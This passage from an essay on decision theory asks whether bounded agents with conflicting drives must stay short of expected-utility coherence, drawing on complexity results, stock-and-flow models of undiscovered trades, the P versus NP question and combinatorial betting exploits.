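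Drives that are simple separately can also be hard to satisfy together. Suppose one drive depends on how neighbouring blocks of the same day fit together, and another on how the same block fits with itself on successive days. Each drive alone links the blocks in separate chains, which dynamic bracketing handles easily, but their weighted sum links them in a grid. With three yes-or-no blocks a day, the agent can still plan day by day, because each day has only eight possible patterns, but that number doubles with each extra block. Occasionally the sum is simpler than either drive alone, as when two evenings are complements for one drive and equally strong substitutes for the other, so their effects cancel.

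Contracts may therefore lead the drives to agree on a weighted sum that the agent can't maximise. If the sum is one of the objectives the trilemma covers, honest drives would have reason to prefer an incoherent rule that guarantees half of the best total over a coherent one that guarantees almost nothing. But the greedy rule protects the status quo no better than other approximate methods.

The theorems also require a rule that works for every menu, of any length. A tractable rule can choose perfectly from any one menu by memorising the answer, and Camara points out that it can do the same for any finite collection of menus. A person whose weeks are much alike might learn the best plan for most of them without a general method, but those memorised plans would not cover new circumstances.

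Like the earlier hardness results, the theorems concern the worst case. *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) gives the example of a method that takes a minute for 99% of menus and a year for the rest. A sensible person might give the method a minute and settle for something adequate if it hasn't finished. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but it isn't coherent, because the axioms allow no exceptions. On this view, anyone who objects to worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible standard of rationality. Such a standard might be good enough for an agent's drives, since they would lose something in only 1% of cases.

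The results also do not depend on brains working like computers. If someone could reliably maximise one of the intractable utility functions, other people could encode hard problems as menus, present them to that person, and infer the solutions from the choices.

### What a record of choices can show

Economists often defend utility maximisation by saying that people need only choose as if they were maximising something. Bossaerts and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that if a person's choices match the solutions to an intractable problem, the person must have solved it, whatever mental process they used. But a set of choices may fit several utility functions, and one of them might be easy to maximise.

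In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that if any utility function explains a finite list of a consumer's purchases, given the prices and budget at the time of each, then so does one that is tractable to maximise. In a related article, *Complexity and economics* (2011), they add that this function is easy to maximise for every budget, including those not in the data. A consumer's purchases therefore can't show that the consumer has been solving intractable problems.

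Camara reaches such a different conclusion because the theorems cover everything an agent would choose, including from menus it never faces. Choices between every possible pair of lotteries determine a coherent agent's utility function, except for its zero and unit, while a finite list of purchases is consistent with many such functions.

A consistent record is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the mutually beneficial trades among its drives. If a hundred weeks of someone's shopping fit some utility function, they also fit one that is easy to maximize, but that function needn't be a weighted sum of the drives' utilities. A person who always bought what their income drive preferred would have a perfectly consistent record, however poorly those choices served their drives for rest and company.

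### Conflict in a well-designed brain

An agent with limited resources may also need to learn quickly more urgently than it needs to be coherent. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty keep an agent's choices consistent as evidence comes in, but don't ensure that it learns quickly. An organism that must adapt fast to survive may do better to learn quickly, even if some of its choices are inconsistent.

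Conflict between drives may have a similar explanation. It seems maladaptive compared with a single smooth decision process, so it is puzzling that natural selection hasn't removed it. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if the whole system has a single purpose.

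For example, an animal might have one simple circuit that always pushes it towards food and another that always pushes it away from danger. A circuit that weighed food against danger correctly in every situation might make better choices, but it could be too large for the animal's brain. The two conflicting circuits might then be the best design available. Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that such designs can be optimal, but it doesn't show that people's drives conflict for this reason.

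In the contracting argument, if a conflict leaves preferences strongly incomplete, the drives could still gain from a contract. In Livnat and Pippenger's model, conflict can remain even when the system is doing as well as its limits allow. But they judge the system by its overall purpose, which may differ from what its drives want. For example, if natural selection shaped a person's drives for sugar and rest to keep the person healthy, a weekend of resting and eating cake could be a Pareto improvement for both drives without improving the person's health.

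## Whether the shortfall is permanent

A search can be hard without keeping an agent short of expected-utility coherence for ever. The case for a permanent shortfall needs five premises:

1. However many trades the drives make, others that would benefit them remain.
2. Finding those trades takes more computation or communication than the agent has.
3. More computing power doesn't change this.
4. No single agreement can spare the drives the search.
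5. An agent with undiscovered trades falls short of expected-utility coherence.

### Do better trades always remain?

In a world that never changes, the first premise is false. Drives that keep their agreements never lose a trade they have found. Each trade also leaves fewer improvements to find, because anything that improves on the new arrangement would have improved on the old one too. If the number of possible arrangements is finite, the improvements eventually run out.

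So better trades can remain forever only if new ones keep arising, as they do in ordinary life. For example, a friend moves to town, an employer allows people to work from home on Fridays, or the drive for company loses interest in late parties. Even a slightly larger pepperoni pizza meant that John and David needed a new contract.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how arrivals and discoveries balance. Let S be the number of undiscovered trades. New ones arise at a rate of a per year, and the drives find each undiscovered one at a rate of m per year, so a trade waits 1/m years on average. The stock then changes at the rate

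dS/dt = a − mS.

It grows when S is below a/m and shrinks when S is above it, so it settles at a/m. Suppose 12 new trades arise each year and each waits two years on average, which makes m equal to 0.5. The stock settles at 24. An agent that starts with 100 undiscovered trades has about 52 after two years, 34 after four and 25 after ten. Other rates give other results:

| Change | a | m | Stock settles at |
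|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Search twice as fast | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Search ten times as fast | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Search and arrivals both twice as fast | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| No new trades | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The stock of undiscovered trades vanishes only if new trades stop arriving or m grows without limit. In this sense the first premise holds for any agent in a changing world. But no individual trade stays undiscovered forever, and if new trades stopped arriving, the stock of 24 would fall below one in a little over six years.

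Real trades vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose 11 of the 12 new trades each year are easy and take three months to find on average, while the twelfth is hard and takes twenty years. The stock of unfound trades then contains 2.75 easy trades and 20 hard ones. Almost nine-tenths of the trades the agent is missing are hard, even though only a twelfth of new trades are.

Some trades also lapse before anyone finds them, like the pizza contract that John and David thought of too late. If each undiscovered trade lapses at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the drives still find it at a rate of 0.5 a year, the stock of undiscovered trades settles at 12 instead of 24. Even though this stock is smaller, the agent is worse off, because half of its trades now lapse before it can make them.

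Andersson and Sandholm found in their experiments that trades can also make other trades possible. If each trade discovered makes half a new trade possible on average, the total rises from 24 to 48.

### What approximation leaves over

The second premise is too strong as a general claim, because solvers find the best combination of trades in most realistic test markets and the hardness results concern the worst case. But the premise requires only that some of the remaining trades be too hard to find, and an agent that has already found the easy ones will be left mostly with hard ones.

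An agent with a good approximate plan and a tight upper limit on the possible surplus can show that the trades it is missing aren't worth much, even if it can't find them. This helps less when every drive can veto any plan that leaves it worse off, because then no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the surplus unless P equals NP.

### Faster computers and a week of fixed length

Extra computing power helps most with problems that already have fast methods. The table gives the largest problem that three kinds of method can finish in a day, first at a billion steps a second and then at a thousand times that speed:

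| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Billion steps a second | Thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | About 44,000 | About 442,000 |
| 2ⁿᐟ² | 92 | 112 |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 |

The middle row applies to Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. The equal-split problem is a special case. The best known methods take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Solving the problem for 60 blocks of time therefore takes about a second, even if their lengths are many digits long. For 120 blocks, the same method takes around 36 years.

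The third premise therefore holds for hard problems that keep growing, but a week has a fixed length. Trying every combination of sixty changes would take 13 days instead of 36 years on a computer a thousand times faster, and about 20 minutes on one a million times faster. If the agent only has to search those combinations, a fast enough computer can solve its problem.

The agent could always take on a larger problem by planning several weeks together or considering changes it used to ignore. Computing power can also create new options, as online shops did for shoppers. In the stock model, an advance that doubles both arrivals and discoveries leaves the number of undiscovered trades unchanged.

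### The status of P versus NP

A fast method for NP-hard problems would weaken the second premise more than any faster machine would. If P equals NP, every problem in coNP and Σ₂ᵖ is also tractable. Drives could quickly test whether their timetable is Pareto optimal and find an envy-free optimum if one exists. The lower bounds on communication would still hold, but they matter less to drives that can read one another's short descriptions.

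P versus NP was still unsolved on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related conjecture, that the classes VP and VNP differ. VP and VNP are counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Many experts saw the conjecture as a step towards settling P versus NP, but nobody yet knows whether the proofs will help.

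Most researchers still expect P and NP to differ. Aaronson put the probability at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This estimate had been 97%, then fell to 95% in October and rose slightly after the VP and VNP proofs. Fortnow also believes the classes differ, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no person or machine will prove it in his lifetime.

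Aaronson's confidence fell in October because OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic published a refutation as well, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For n variables, OpenAI's method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

2 to the power of (n log log n / √log n),

up to a constant in the exponent. This is eventually less than any true exponential, but still far more than any polynomial.

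The refutation does not speed up any search in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The method also gives no new result for Subset Sum, because translating that problem into 3SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation does affect one result about coherence. Camara's theorem about Hadwiger separability relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis is now false too, because a method that needs no prepared note still works when given one. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a new proof. The trilemma and Camara's result for symmetric utility functions rest on weaker assumptions, which the refutation doesn't affect.

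Neither answer to P versus NP would settle what a particular agent can do. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the classes could differ while existing solvers handle every problem people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. A person planning a week may gain very little from it.

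### Agreeing on weights once

Suppose the drives agree once on a set of weights, and the agent then makes every decision by maximising the weighted sum of their utilities. No drive can veto anything after that, so the agent doesn't have to look for changes that suit them all. If every weight is positive, any Pareto improvement raises the weighted sum, so an agent that maximises the sum misses none. The weights also cover unforeseen options. If a friend offers a spare concert ticket, the agent compares the weighted sums for accepting and declining, and the drives don't need a new contract.

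How much work remains depends on the drives' values. If the values are additive, each block goes to the drive with the highest weighted value for it, so undiscovered trades don't accumulate. If blocks are complements, maximising the weighted sum can be as hard as any of the earlier problems. But approximation becomes more useful, because a plan that achieves most of the maximum total no longer has to leave every drive above its status quo.

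It is less clear that the drives would accept the weights in the first place. In the twelve-week plan, the status quo gives rest a utility of 48 and company 36. Give rest a weight of w and company a weight of 1 − w:

| Rest's weight | What rest gets | Rest's utility | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Nothing | 0 | 72 |
| Exactly 0.4 | Any number of weekend days | 0 to 72 | 72 to 24 |
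| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | All the weekend days | 72 | 24 |
| Above 0.5 | Everything | 96 | 0 |

Only a weight of exactly 0.4 can leave both drives at least as well off as before. Even that weight leaves the weekend days tied, so the drives have to agree separately that rest gets between 16 and 18 of them. A small error would also ruin the agreement. If a weekend day turned out to be worth 2.9 to rest instead of 3, a weight of 0.4 would give every day to company, and rest would fall from 48 to 0.

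This example is so sensitive to the weights because the utilities are linear. When returns diminish, a range of weights can lead to the same compromise. For instance, Alice and Bob split their cake evenly at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3, as long as they agree about its colour.

The agent needs to establish only that each drive will probably do better under the proposed weights than under the status quo, not exactly how well it will do. It could estimate this by planning a sample of typical weeks with the proposed weights. It should use the same planning method that it will use later, however rough, because the drives' actual results will depend on that method. With a hundred sample weeks, the error in a drive's average utility is typically about a tenth of the variation from week to week. If a drive's utility usually varies by 5, the error is about 0.5, so the sample can reveal a gain of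 2 but not a gain of 0.2.

A sample of ordinary weeks is little help when the agent starts a new job or has a first child, and a new parent may acquire a drive that has no weight. Guaranteeing each drive a minimum would protect it, but every plan would then face the same constraints that made vetoes so troublesome. Raising the weight of any drive that falls behind is easy, but the exchange rate between drives would then depend on what had happened so far, and the agent's choices might no longer fit a fixed utility function over outcomes.

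Wentworth and Lorell also concede in *Why Not Subagents?* that an option's value to a drive can change as time runs out or news arrives, so they expect that the drives will have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences. A policy can allow for any change the drives foresee, but for other changes they have to rely on the weights or negotiate again.

The fourth premise therefore fails when the drives' values are additive and the future is fairly predictable. In other cases, a single agreement can end the search for acceptable trades, but the agent still has to search for good plans.

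### Missing trades without being incoherent

The fifth premise wrongly equates coherence with efficiency. An agent that values only its present timetable is coherent no matter how many trades it misses. The premise is more plausible for drives that keep their vetoes, because a contract they haven't found might have filled a gap in the agent's preferences.

Once the drives agree on weights, the agent has complete preferences, even if it can't find the option that ranks highest. Its choices may still be incoherent because it relies on approximate methods. The trilemma implies that, for many objectives, a tractable rule can guarantee the drives a reasonable share of the best result only if it is incoherent. Such an agent could therefore be better off staying incoherent permanently.

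The premises support the claim that bounded agents in a changing world will usually have some undiscovered trades. Whether those agents are also incoherent depends on how their drives make decisions together. The premises therefore don't support the broader claim that every bounded agent must remain incoherent.

### Exploiters have to search too

A common reason to expect agents to become coherent anyway is that other people can take money from incoherent ones. An agent whose drives can each veto a trade is hard to exploit this way, but one with inconsistent prices is more vulnerable.

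Suppose an agent will pay 70p for each of three tickets on a race. One pays £1 if Ash finishes ahead of Birch, one if Birch finishes ahead of Cedar, and one if Cedar finishes ahead of Ash. At most two of these can happen. Someone who sells the agent all three tickets collects £2.10 and pays out no more than £2, so they make at least 10p. They could lose money if they sold only one or two.

The trick is easy to spot with three runners, but with many runners and offers, an exploiter has to search for a set of bets that fit together in this way. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008) reports that this search is NP-hard when each bet is on one runner finishing ahead of another. It is tractable for another type of bet, such as a bet that a runner will finish in one of several chosen positions, if the exploiter can take a fraction of each bet.

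Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, in *Betting Boolean-Style*, studied bets on any logical combination of yes-or-no events, such as "rain on Saturday, and either a strike or a heatwave". They asked whether an auctioneer can accept some of the bets on offer without risking a loss. An exploiter looking through an agent's offers has the same problem. Its difficulty depends on the number of events and on whether the exploiter can take part of a bet:

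| Events | Can take part of a bet | Must take all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Few (about log n) | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Many (about n) | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Here n measures the size of the problem. Ten events have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so a linear program can include a constraint for each. Fifty events have over a quadrillion, too many to list in practice, and even a single ticket can then be hard to judge. Suppose the agent will pay a penny for a ticket that pays £1 if every condition on a long list holds. Selling the agent this ticket guarantees a profit exactly when the conditions contradict one another, and checking whether they do can be as hard as 3SAT.

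Agents can therefore be inconsistent for a long time without anyone being able to profit from it. However, an exploiter needs only one opportunity and can look wherever the search is easiest. It can also create a problem whose answer it already knows. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and online encryption depends on that difficulty, according to Quanta Magazine. An exploiter could multiply two secret primes and offer bets on the last digit of the smaller one. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so an agent that couldn't factor the product might think 25p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a given digit is correct. Because the exploiter knows the digit, it could sell the agent tickets only on the other three.

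Staying consistent can be just as hard. An agent can defend itself by quoting prices that all fit a single set of probabilities, as a standard type of automated market maker does. But *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) shows that those prices are #P-hard to compute, even if every bet concerns only two events. #P problems ask how many solutions exist, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as any problem in NP. An agent can protect itself with much less computation by refusing any bet it can't assess, although it will then turn down some good ones.

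### Gains that nobody else takes

An undiscovered trade leaves the drives worse off than they could have been, even if no exploiter ever appears. The person whose drives blocked both extra work and extra free time gave up £10 and an hour every weekend, or £520 and 52 hours over a year.

This reply gives the agent a reason to look for more trades, but a weaker reason to look for all of them. Competition does not require it to find them all either, because its rivals also have to search. An agent can leave many trades undiscovered and still do well if its rivals miss at least as much. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or natural selection might complete an agent's preferences in advance, but a designer has limited computing power too, and natural selection can favour only the variants that happen to arise.

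The stock model gives a rough idea of where the pressure stops. Suppose each undiscovered trade costs the drives v hours a year, and searching at rate m takes km hours a year. The total loss is

va/m + km,

which is lowest when m = √(va/k). The stock is then √(ak/v), which is above zero whenever search has any cost.

With 12 new trades a year, v = 4 and k = 192, the best rate of discovery is 0.5. The agent spends 96 hours a year searching and loses another 96 to the 24 trades it hasn't found. If it searched twice as fast, it would lose only 48 hours to undiscovered trades, but the search would take 192. If searching at a given rate took a quarter as many hours, the best rate would leave 12 trades undiscovered instead of 24. For it to leave only one, the hours would have to fall by a factor of 576.
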